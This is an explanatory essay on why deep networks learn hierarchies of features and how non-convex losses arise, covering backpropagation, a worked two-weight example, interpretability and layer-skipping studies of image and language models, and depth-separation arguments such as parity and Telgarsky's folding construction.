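# Why deep networks learn hierarchies of features, and how the loss function shapes them

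## What are features, losses and non-convex training?

Deep learning fits a function called a neural network to examples. The network is a chain of layers, each of which computes its numbers from those of the layer before, and it is "deep" if it has several layers. The usual explanation for why deep learning works is that later layers build complex features of the input out of simpler ones, and that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, finds such features even though success is not guaranteed in general for this kind of training problem.

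*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what goes into such a system: an architecture (the layers and their connections), data, a task in the form of a number to minimise, and a learning rule that updates the network. Anyone with the network can record every number in it at every moment of training. The paper therefore attributes the difficulty of understanding these systems to their complexity rather than to opacity.

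### Layers, weights and features

Take a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Its input is a grey picture 28 pixels on a side, which makes 784 numbers. A first hidden layer of 100 units computes 100 new numbers from these, a second hidden layer of 50 units computes 50 numbers from the 100, and an output layer turns the 50 into ten scores, one per digit. The digit with the highest score is the network's answer. ("Hidden" just means neither input nor output.)

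Every hidden unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a non-linear function to produce its activation. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a non-linear function, two layers in a row would be equivalent to one, because multiplying by one matrix and then another is the same as multiplying once by their product. The digit classifier has 84,060 adjustable weights and biases, while the largest current systems have hundreds of billions.

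Suppose one unit in the first hidden layer has positive weights on a short horizontal band of pixels near the top of the picture, and negative weights just above and below that band. Its activation is high for pictures with a horizontal stroke there and zero for most others. A feature is a property of the input that a unit responds to, in this case a horizontal stroke near the top. A unit in the second hidden layer could combine this activation with that of a unit for slanted strokes, and so respond to something close to a 7. That would be a hierarchy of features, with later ones computed from simpler, earlier ones. In a 2015 review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton describe the same progression for photographs, from edges to motifs made of edges to parts of objects. The units for the 7 are invented, and finding out what real trained networks contain requires experiments.

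A feature does not need its own unit. Like much current work, *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input that a layer encodes as a direction in its activation space. The 100 activations of the digit classifier's first hidden layer are the coordinates of a point in a 100-dimensional space. The "linear representation hypothesis" is the working assumption that this point is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its pattern is present in the picture. A layer's representation of an input is the full list of activations it produces for that input, so the digit classifier has two hidden representations of every picture, one of 100 numbers and one of 50.

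This kind of training first became interesting because nobody has to design the features. In an early example small enough to check by hand, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a network with six on/off inputs, two hidden units and one output to detect whether the input pattern was mirror-symmetric. A single input gives no evidence about symmetry, so the network needs hidden units. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, each hidden unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign on mirrored positions, so the contributions from a symmetric pattern cancelled to zero. The weights on each side had sizes in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other pattern could cancel. The paper contrasts this network with the perceptron, an older design whose "feature analysers" had input connections fixed by hand and so learned no representation.

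### The loss, and how training lowers it

Training the digit classifier takes labelled pictures and a loss function, which is the number that training tries to make small. It measures how wrong the outputs are. For classification the standard choice is cross-entropy. It first converts the ten scores s into probabilities, by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum, and then takes the negative logarithm of the probability p of the correct digit c:

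L = −ln p(c), where p(k) = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_0) + … + exp(s_9))

With cross-entropy, a network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, while one that gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01. Squared error, the older alternative, sets a target for each score (for example, 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest) and adds up the squared differences between the scores and their targets. In both cases, the loss for the whole training set is the average over its pictures.

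The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its entry:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Computing the average over all the pictures before every step would be slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Yann LeCun, in *Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides, compares it to walking down a mountain in fog towards a village in the valley, always in the direction of steepest descent, with each sample giving only a noisy reading of which direction that is.

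Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute all 84,060 rates of change in one forward and one backward pass, without nudging each weight separately. The forward pass computes and stores all the activations. The backward pass starts at the output with an error signal for each score, which for cross-entropy is the probability minus the target. If the picture is a 7 and the network assigns probability 0.6 to 7 and 0.3 to 1, the signals are −0.4 for 7 and +0.3 for 1. The gradient entry for any weight is the signal at the unit it feeds, times the activation of the unit it comes from. To get the signal for a hidden unit, the backward pass adds up the signals of the units above it, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's non-linear function. It then repeats this one layer further down.

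With this recipe, hidden units that start with identical weights receive identical signals and stay identical, so Rumelhart and colleagues started from small random weights "to break symmetry". The gradient for an early layer also contains the weights of the later layers as factors.

### Convex in the outputs, not in the weights

A loss is convex if, between any two parameter settings, its graph never rises above the straight line joining its values at those settings. At the midpoint, for example, the loss can be no higher than the average of the two end values. Convex losses are easier to minimise because the loss is at its lowest wherever the gradient is zero. A non-convex loss breaks the convexity condition for at least one pair of settings, so its gradient may be zero where the loss is not at its lowest.

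*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) points out that a regression or cross-entropy cost is convex as a function of the network's outputs but in general highly non-convex as a function of its parameters. This is why people can call cross-entropy convex and still call training a deep network on it a non-convex problem. The problem would be easy if training could adjust the ten scores for each picture directly, but it can only adjust weights, and the weights of one layer multiply the results of another.

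Swapping two first-layer units in a trained copy of the digit classifier, along with all their connections, changes neither its function nor its loss. Averaging the original and swapped weights makes the two units identical, each a blend of two features that used to be separate, so the network in effect loses one of them. The midpoint rule for convex functions would require the averaged network's loss to be no higher than the original's, but it is usually higher.

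The problem can also arise without multiplying layers. Sontag and Sussmann's *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima* constructs a set of 125 training examples on which a network with no hidden layer has a local minimum (a setting that no small change improves) that is not the best one available. This happens because the network combines squared error with an S-shaped output function. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth's *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* shows that with this combination, the number of local minima can grow exponentially in the number of inputs. Switching a single neuron of this kind to cross-entropy makes its training convex, but no change of loss does the same for a network with hidden layers.

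### The smallest example

The simplest case has two weights. It comes from LeCun's 2007 talk *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, which considered a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output that must map 0.5 to 0.5 and −0.5 to −0.5. In a linear version, with no ReLU or other bend, the hidden activation is w1·x and the output is w2·w1·x. The squared error is the same for both examples, so the average loss is

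L(w1, w2) = 0.25 (1 − w1·w2)²

The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give zero loss. Their midpoint is (0, 0), where the output is always zero and the loss is 0.25. A convex loss would have to be zero there too, so this loss is not convex in the weights, even though the network only multiplies its input by a constant. As a function of that constant, p = w1·w2, the loss is the parabola 0.25(1 − p)², which is convex.

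The origin is a saddle point because the gradient there is zero and the loss falls in some directions but rises in others. Along w1 = w2 = t, the loss is 0.25(1 − t²)², which at first falls as t moves away from 0. Along w1 = −w2 = t, the loss is 0.25(1 + t²)², which rises. The curvatures in these two directions, measured per unit of distance, are −0.5 and +0.5.

The gradient of this loss is −0.5(1 − w1·w2)·w2 for w1 and −0.5(1 − w1·w2)·w1 for w2, so gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the other. Near the origin both weights are small and progress is slow. Starting from (0.1, 0.1) with a learning rate of 1, the first three steps reduce the loss only from 0.245 to 0.199. The next three reduce it to 0.020, and after eight steps both weights are 0.998. Gradient descent doesn't move at all if it starts at exactly (0, 0), and from (0.1, −0.1) it converges to the saddle at the origin.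 Random starting weights have almost no chance of falling exactly on the line w2 = −w1, where this happens.

Every setting with w1·w2 = 1 solves the task, so the solutions form the two branches of a hyperbola. In *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026) analyze the same loss multiplied by two and show that, for very small steps, w1² − w2² stays constant throughout training. The starting point therefore determines the path and which of the infinitely many solutions training reaches.

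If either weight is fixed at a non-zero value, the loss is a parabola in the other. More generally, Baldi describes linear networks with two layers of weights, where the squared error is convex in one layer's weights when the other layer's are fixed, but the full surface has many saddle points and no local minima worse than the global one. Other losses can have a similar shape. *Linear Speedup in Saddle-Point Escape for Decentralized Non-Convex Optimization* (2019) uses a two-layer linear network with cross-entropy and a small penalty on large weights, and the resulting loss has a single saddle at zero and minima in opposite quadrants.

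The midpoint test also works on real networks. In *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, Goodfellow and Vinyals (2014) trained a digit classifier twice from different random seeds and measured the loss along the straight line between the two solutions. They found a barrier in the middle and concluded that each solution was a separate local minimum. The barrier proves that the loss is non-convex, but a straight line can't establish that the minima are separate, because a curved path might avoid the barrier. In the two-weight network, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss and their midpoint has a loss of about 0.08, yet the loss stays at zero along the hyperbola that joins them. Goodfellow and Vinyals also found that the loss descended almost smoothly along the line from the starting weights to a finished solution, an early hint that a non-convex loss need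 not be hard to minimize.

### Kernel methods: fixed features, convex training

Leaving the features untrained avoids all of this. A kernel method for the digit task stores the training pictures and, for each new picture, computes its similarity to every stored one with a fixed formula, the kernel. The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, decreases smoothly as the distance between two pictures grows. Each score is a weighted sum of the similarities. LeCun describes this as a two-layer network in which the very large first layer has one template per training example and only the second layer is trainable.

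The scores are linear in the trainable weights, so averaging two sets of weights averages their scores, and a loss that is convex in the scores is also convex in the weights. Gradient descent works here too. Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism* that gradient descent is not specific to deep learning, which is distinguished by the class of functions it trains.

Convex training finds the best use of the features it has but cannot repair them, even in a model with two weights. If w1 is fixed at 1 and only w2 is trained, the loss is 0.25(1 − w2)², which reaches zero at w2 = 1. If w1 is fixed at 0.1, the minimum moves to w2 = 10 and the parabola is a hundred times flatter. If w1 is fixed at 0, the loss stays at 0.25 whatever w2 is. LeCun said in 2007 that hard tasks such as vision need learned hierarchies and that these "inevitably lead to non-convex loss functions".

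In practice, deep networks are sometimes similar to kernel methods. Very wide networks can enter the lazy regime, in which the weights barely change during training and the features stay roughly as they started. Simon and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how to define feature learning, but that all the definitions require at least that the hidden activations for a given input change during training.

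We need to explain why training on a non-convex loss produces a hierarchy of features when nothing in the update rule specifies one, and how much the choice of loss affects which features appear. The loss acts on the hidden layers only through the error signals at the output, and the features that result also depend on the architecture, the data and the starting weights. Even in the two-weight network, the loss alone doesn't determine the hidden unit's activation, which is x at (1, 1) and −x at (−1, −1), although the loss is zero at both.

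## Do trained networks contain hierarchies of features?

The statement that trained networks contain hierarchies of features can mean three different things. The weakest claim is that features in later layers respond to more abstract properties of the input, such as dogs instead of edges. A stronger claim is that the network builds these abstract features from simpler ones, for example by computing its dog feature from features for snouts, eyes and fur. The strongest is that the network performs well because it composes features this way. People often cite evidence for the first claim as if it proved the other two.

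In a plain chain of layers, layer 5 receives input only from layer 4, so its features are necessarily built from layer 4's units. They form a hierarchy of features only if they are computed mainly from recognisable earlier features. A dog detector could instead combine thousands of units, each with a small weight, that respond to nothing anyone could name, and then the network would have an abstract feature with no hierarchy beneath it.

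### What image networks respond to, layer by layer

The classic evidence for abstraction comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which trained an eight-layer convolutional network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Such a network applies each small filter of weights at every position in the picture, producing a map of where that filter's feature occurs. A first-layer filter can be viewed as a small picture, but a layer-4 filter acts on the outputs of layer 3, so looking at its weights reveals little.

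Zeiler and Fergus traced a layer-4 activation back to pixels by setting every other activation in the layer to zero and running the network's operations in reverse. They undid pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, by putting each value back where the maximum had been. They then applied the ReLU and the transposed filters, and repeated these steps down to the image. They did this for each unit's nine strongest activations.

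Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to text and to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 responded to features more specific to particular classes, such as dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in varied poses. One layer-5 unit responded most to photographs that seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

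These pictures are evidence only of abstraction. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that, apart from the ReLU step, the projection is the same calculation as the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. That gradient sums each pixel's influence over every path through the network, so the picture shows which pixels mattered but not which intermediate features carried their influence. Somebody also has to look at the picture and name what is in it, which *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) considers a major limitation because that person is typically an author of the method.

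Zeiler and Fergus also used a less subjective measure. They kept the trained network fixed, fitted a linear classifier (now called a linear probe) to the activations of one layer at a time, and tested it on a smaller set of object photographs. Accuracy rose from 44.8% with layer 1 to 86.2% with layer 5, which means that a weighted sum of activations separates object categories better in later layers.

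In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) calculated which concept each unit detected, instead of having a person name it. They gathered images with pixel-level labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts and whole objects. For each unit, they marked the positions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared this region with the labelled region for each concept. The score was the area where the two regions overlapped divided by the total area they covered, and a unit that scored above 0.04 counted as a detector for its best-matching concept. In AlexNet, the design that Zeiler and Fergus had modified, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, and more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth.

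An overlap of 4% is a low threshold, and a texture detector that happens to fire on an object might pass it. But a unit with a low score can still be a usable detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an aeroplane unit with an overlap of 9.0%. A threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's aeroplanes from its other classes with 85.6% accuracy (weighting the two groups equally). The unit came from VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene without any object labels. Units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object and 22 kinds of part, compared with 28 and 25 two layers earlier.

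The 2017 concept list had 584 objects and only 11 colours, which makes late layers look more varied than early ones but doesn't explain why the number of object detectors grows from layer to layer. In the same 2017 paper, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The trained units therefore line up with concepts far better than random directions do. But the rotated layer holds the same information, and if the next layer undoes the rotation, every output of the network stays the same. So the count measures how well concepts align with units and can't explain performance.

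Abstraction also does not always increase towards the output. The 2020 study examined a generator as well, a network that turns a random vector into a picture, in this case of a kitchen. Of its 15 layers, layer 5 had the widest variety of object and part detectors. A generator's final layers must produce pixels, so there is no reason to expect its most abstract features there.

### Reading composition off the weights

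In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested composition directly by examining the weights between features they had already identified, mainly in InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier. They identified features with a different kind of visualisation, in which they kept the weights fixed and used the gradient to change an image's pixels until a unit responded strongly. Everything in the resulting image is there because it raised the activation. They checked the result against photographs that strongly activated the unit and against artificial images.

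The best-documented case from Olah and colleagues is a family of curve detectors, each of which responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. The weights connecting an earlier, simpler curve detector to one of these form a 5-by-5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later detector adds up evidence for short curved pieces along a longer curve. The weights from earlier detectors with the opposite orientation are negative. Olah and colleagues then set all the weights of a curve detector by hand according to this description, and it behaved much like the trained one.

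Higher in the network, a car detector has positive weights from window detectors at the top of its field of view and from wheel detectors at the bottom. A reader's notes on *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* also list a car-body detector. The circuit for dog heads extends over four layers. Separate pathways detect heads facing left and heads facing right, and inhibit each other. Later units respond to both. A jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been easier to detect, and the researchers were somewhat surprised that gradient descent found the more careful arrangement.

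This is good evidence of composition, at least for these features. Olah and colleagues chose which cases to study, mostly from one network, and left many smaller weights unexplained. They called their general claims speculative and said they had only anecdotal evidence that other networks learn the same features.

Tracing connections from unit to unit is also difficult because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. One InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. This arrangement, called superposition, saves units and works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. But if two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

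### What an intervention adds

Suppose the digit classifier has a second-layer unit that responds perfectly to 7s, but all ten of its outgoing weights are zero. Visualising the unit would produce a clean 7, and a linear probe on its layer would detect 7s with high accuracy, yet deleting the unit would not change the network's output. A visualisation shows what excites a unit, and a probe shows what a newly trained classifier could extract from a layer. Neither shows what the network's own later layers use, so neither can establish that composition causes good performance.

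In an intervention, researchers change one thing and measure the effect on the output. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph. The probability of the correct class dropped when the square covered the object, so the network was not relying on the surroundings alone. In 2020, Bau and colleagues intervened on hidden units. They forced units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer to output zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes. The four units that mattered most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four of the 512 units reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was still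 77.7%.

The same pattern held on average across all the scene classes. So the trained network computes scenes from objects, and its accuracy depends on doing so. This supports composition for the last step and partly supports the performance claim. But a different network might do equally well without object detectors, and we would have to train one to find out.

Zeiler and Fergus removed layers from AlexNet and retrained what was left from scratch. The full network's single best guess was wrong 40.5% of the time. The error rose to 45.4% without layers 3 and 4, and to 44.8% without layers 6 and 7, although those last two held most of the weights. Without all four layers, the error was 71.3% on new photographs and 71.1% on the training photographs, so the shallow network could not fit even the examples it had seen. They concluded that overall depth mattered more than any particular layer.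 This is direct evidence that depth helps, but the four-layer network was also much smaller, and they didn't examine whether the deeper networks gained by composing features.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) also used retraining, but to measure how closely each layer's features are tied to the task. They split ImageNet at random into two tasks, A and B, of 500 classes each. They trained an eight-layer network on A, copied its first n layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. Using features from one task for another is called transfer. Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly at layer 3 and more from layer 4 on. Transfer was worse when one task had only man-made things and the other only natural ones.

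Early features are therefore general, and late ones are more specific to the task. This fits the abstraction claim, but a feature can be specific to a task without being abstract.

The control experiment is more informative about composition. Yosinski and colleagues also copied and froze the first n layers of a network trained on B, then retrained the upper layers from scratch on B. Accuracy fell when they cut the network in the middle, most of all after layers 4 and 5, even though the original upper layers had reached full accuracy using the same features. The researchers inferred that features in neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during joint training. At layers 3 to 5, this effect accounted for more of the drop in transfer accuracy than task-specific features did.

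### Stages of processing in language models

A language model of the current kind, a transformer, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Layers change these vectors by addition:

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector entering layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention step brings in from other tokens, and m(l) is the output of a small network applied to each token separately. The last vector gives the scores for the next token. Because each layer only adds to a running total, a late layer can use what was there before the middle layers without using anything they added. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that later layers build on the features of earlier ones, so whether they do has to be tested.

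*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used probes to find where BERT, an early transformer, represents different kinds of information about language. Information about parts of speech was concentrated earliest in the network, followed by sentence structure, names, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Engineers used to arrange separate language-processing programs in the same order. The order held on average, but on individual sentences BERT could revise an early decision based on later ones.

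*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes that models that predict the next token work in four stages. They first join tokens into larger units, then build features, then turn these into candidate predictions, and finally suppress what is irrelevant. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence somewhat differently. It found that the top candidates in early layers are mostly common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context.

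In language models, as in the image generator, the most abstract layers may be in the middle. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports on probes that estimate how hard a problem is. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained in one language and tested in another worked best at around layer 14, while probes trained and tested in the same language worked best at around layer 30. The model has to output a word in a particular language, so it makes sense that a language-independent signal is easiest to read before the final layers.

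The stages may also be less distinct than their names suggest. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) examines which properties of a text best predict the local shape of its representations. The number of tokens mattered most in early layers and the proportion of nouns was prominent in middle layers, but several properties recurred throughout. The paper concludes that layers appear to differ more in how they weight sources of information than in which sources they use. All of this evidence concerns the order in which information appears, so it bears on abstraction at most.

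### Do language models use their depth to compose?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for composition and found little of it. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, usually on ten school maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them substantially, but skipping one in the second half had little effect. The late layers still mattered for predicting the next token, but skipping them only at earlier tokens hardly affected the tokens that followed. Late layers therefore seemed to adjust the current prediction more or less independently of each other, without producing intermediate results for other layers to use.

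If a model solved problems in steps, problems with more steps should need later layers. Csordás and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by that layer's effect on later computation. This average didn't rise with the number of reasoning steps in a question or with the difficulty of a maths problem. They also fitted linear maps from each layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to each layer of a separately trained 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. This test is weaker than it looks, because a map can predict most of a vector well and still miss a new feature that occupies a single direction.

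Even so, in a few pairs of layers, not always close together, the later layer did build directly on the earlier one's output. Small models that the team trained from scratch on maths problems used more layers for later steps. They also used more of their depth on the answer when the loss covered only the answer and not the question, which is often unpredictable. This change of loss raised accuracy on longer multiplication and division problems from 41% to 48% in a standard transformer, and from 36% to 63% in a variant that applies the same layers repeatedly. What the loss covers can therefore affect how a network uses its layers, as well as which features it learns.

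*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended this result by estimating where the Qwen-2.5 models stop composing features and start refining predictions. This point came at roughly the same fraction of the depth in models of different sizes, and neither harder tasks nor training for long written reasoning moved it much. But the estimate for the 32-billion-parameter model was 69% of the way through by one measure and 97% by another, and Hu and colleagues acknowledged that their measures were somewhat unstable.

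*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that protein sequence models, like text models, have late layers that do little for later computation, increasingly so as the models grow. But a layer that looks dispensable in one test may be essential in another. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) finds that early layers matter most when the measure is the probability of given text, but that middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and for generating text. According to *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026), the choice of layers to remove changes with the data and objective used to score them, so redundancy is not a fixed property of the network.

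In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why depth helps even without much composition. Suppose that many layers make the same correction, each with an independent error. Averaging over ℓ layers shrinks the error in proportion to 1/√ℓ, and near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should fall as 1/ℓ. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from language models of different sizes and found that this part fell as ℓ to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. They also found that each middle layer turned the vector through a smaller angle in deeper models. By contrast, if extra layers added new levels of abstraction, one would expect the early layers to stay the same and new kinds of change to appear after them.

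They acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same curve. They also allow for a shorter hierarchy, in which groups of similar layers do different jobs. In one test they gave a model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and corrupted the vectors for the landmark's name, so that it no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored one hidden vector at a time and found two groups of layers where this could bring the answer back. The earlier group assembled what the model knew about the landmark, and the later one extracted the city. This two-step composition, spread over many layers, fits both the skipping experiments and the evidence for stages better than a full hierarchy or no hierarchy does.

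Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave the most direct reply to Csordás and colleagues in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*. They thought earlier tests had defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. They used short family stories in which the model must combine a chain of two to ten relationships and give the answer as a single token. In most small models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all chain lengths, but in several larger ones it rose a few layers earlier for short chains. The team also changed one relationship in a story, then copied single hidden vectors from the original run into the altered one to see which restored the original answer. They found that with longer chains, models generally began passing information between tokens in earlier layers.

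After Curth and colleagues trained models further on these stories, the models used their depth more clearly in this way, especially when training could change every weight. Those fully trained models solved harder stories in later layers, as step-by-step composition would predict. But they did worse on stories longer than any in their training, while models trained with only small adjustments to the attention weights kept their accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model already using all its layers has none left for a longer chain. Changing every weight also destroyed the models' general language ability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of composition on performance.

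## Why would a hierarchy of features help, and why does it make training non-convex?

Trained image classifiers build some of their features from simpler ones, and language models do so at least in part. The best-known argument that this should help is older than most of the experiments. In 2007, when many researchers preferred models with convex losses, LeCun used the talk on non-convex loss functions to argue that hard tasks would force them to give convexity up. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, made the case at length, and LeCun and colleagues repeated much of it in their 2015 review. Its premises are roughly these:

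1. Hard perceptual tasks are compositional, with complex patterns built from simpler ones, in speech and text as well as in pictures.
2. A shallow model, with a single layer of simple features, can express such functions only with an enormous number of units. A model with several layers can reuse simpler features and stay small.
3. Nobody can write down the intermediate features by hand for every task, so the model has to learn them.
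4. Learning layers of features makes the loss non-convex in the weights.

If all four hold, any model of reasonable size for these tasks will have a non-convex loss.

Premise 4 is about training the features and has little to do with depth. The two-weight network already has a non-convex loss, and freezing the features makes the loss convex at any depth. A large enough hidden layer can also make training convex. Bengio and LeCun imagine a layer that contains every possible hidden unit from the start, so that training only has to set the output weights, although strictly this works only with infinitely many units. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 2 and on how large a shallow model would have to be.

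### Universal approximation and its price

In the talk, LeCun raised the obvious objection to premise 2, that shallow networks are universal approximators. Cybenko and others proved in 1989 that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as you like. Gaussian kernel machines can do the same. LeCun replied, "Yes. But that says nothing about the efficiency of the representation."

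A lookup table is universal too. It can store any yes-or-no function of 32 bits, but it needs 2³² entries, about 4.3 billion, which Bengio and LeCun give as roughly the limit for a single memory chip in 2006. Each extra input bit doubles the number of entries.

A network with one hidden layer needs few units to approximate a simple function of one variable. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) considers a function that is constant outside the interval from −R to R and never steeper than L. To approximate it with an error of at most δ, the network needs a number of ReLUs at most proportional to R·L/δ. For functions of d variables, however, the number can grow exponentially in d. Universality is therefore consistent with premise 2 but doesn't establish it. To establish it, we need functions that deep models can approximate with far fewer units than shallow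 ones.

### Parity

LeCun's first example was parity. The parity of N bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. An XOR gate computes it for two bits, because it outputs 1 when they differ, and a tree of these gates handles any number. With eight bits, four gates compare the bits in pairs, two gates compare the four results, and a last gate compares those two. This takes seven gates in three layers, and in general N − 1 gates in about log₂ N layers. Each gate is a very small network, since for bits a and b

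XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Now suppose we can use only two layers of logic, in disjunctive normal form. Each term in the first layer is an AND of some bits and negated bits, and the second layer is an OR of all the terms. If a term leaves out bit 5, its value stays the same when bit 5 flips. But flipping any bit changes the parity, so the term would be true for an input with the wrong parity. Every term must therefore include all N bits, so it is true for exactly one input. Half of the 2ᴺ inputs have odd parity, so the formula needs 2ᴺ⁻¹ terms. Eight bits require 128 terms, and 32 bits require more than two billion, compared with 31 gates in the tree.

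Bengio and LeCun report that at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ Gaussians are also needed to compute d-bit parity, if they all have the same width and are centred on points of the input set. A kernel machine uses its training examples as the centres, so it needs at least that many examples.

This is weaker evidence for depth than it looks, because an ordinary network with one hidden layer can compute parity using about N units, as Eldan and Shamir point out. Unit i switches on if at least i of the bits are 1, and the output weights alternate between +1 and −1. If five bits are 1, the first five units are on and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Bengio and LeCun list a two-layer circuit of this type, but they gave it output weights that grow as powers of two, which made it seem less efficient than it is. They also note that d + 1 Gaussians can compute parity if their centres can move away from the training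 points.

Parity is therefore hard for two-layer circuits of AND and OR gates and for kernels with fixed templates, but easy for a shallow network with the right features. This makes parity better evidence for learning features (premise 3) than for stacking them.

The same is true of another example in the chapter, which is closer to vision. Suppose two motifs, each 5 pixels square, can appear independently of each other in a million-pixel picture, with 1,000 possible positions for each. A kernel machine needs a template for every combination of positions, or a million templates with a million pixels each. A network can find each motif separately, using detectors that look at only 25 pixels, so it needs 2 × 25 × 1,000 = 50,000 elementary operations. This saving comes from breaking the picture into parts, and one layer of local detectors is enough for that.

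### Depth from repeated folding

To show that depth matters in neural networks, one has to find a function that no small shallow network can compute, whatever its weights. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, built one by repeating a very simple function:

f(x) = 2x if 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2, and f(x) = 2(1 − x) if 1/2 < x ≤ 1

Three ReLUs in two layers compute it, as ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)). Its graph is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The function folds the interval in the middle, so that x and 1 − x land on the same point, and then stretches the folded half back to full length. Anything later layers do to one half of the interval, they also do to the other. Applying f twice gives two tents and applying it three times gives four, so k applications give 2ᵏ⁻¹ tents.

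The proof that shallow networks can't match deep ones works by counting the straight pieces in the functions they compute. If one function has a pieces and another has b, their sum has at most a + b, but feeding one into the other can produce a·b. Adding units to a layer adds functions together, while adding a layer composes them. A ReLU network with l layers of m units has at most (2m)ˡ pieces, so this bound grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

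Telgarsky turned this into a classification task with 2ᵏ evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. A network with 2k layers of at most two units each labels all of them correctly. For k = 43, this network has 86 layers and at most 172 units. On the same points, any network with two layers of up to 524,288 units each gets at least a sixth of the labels wrong, because it has too few pieces to go up and down as often as the labels do.

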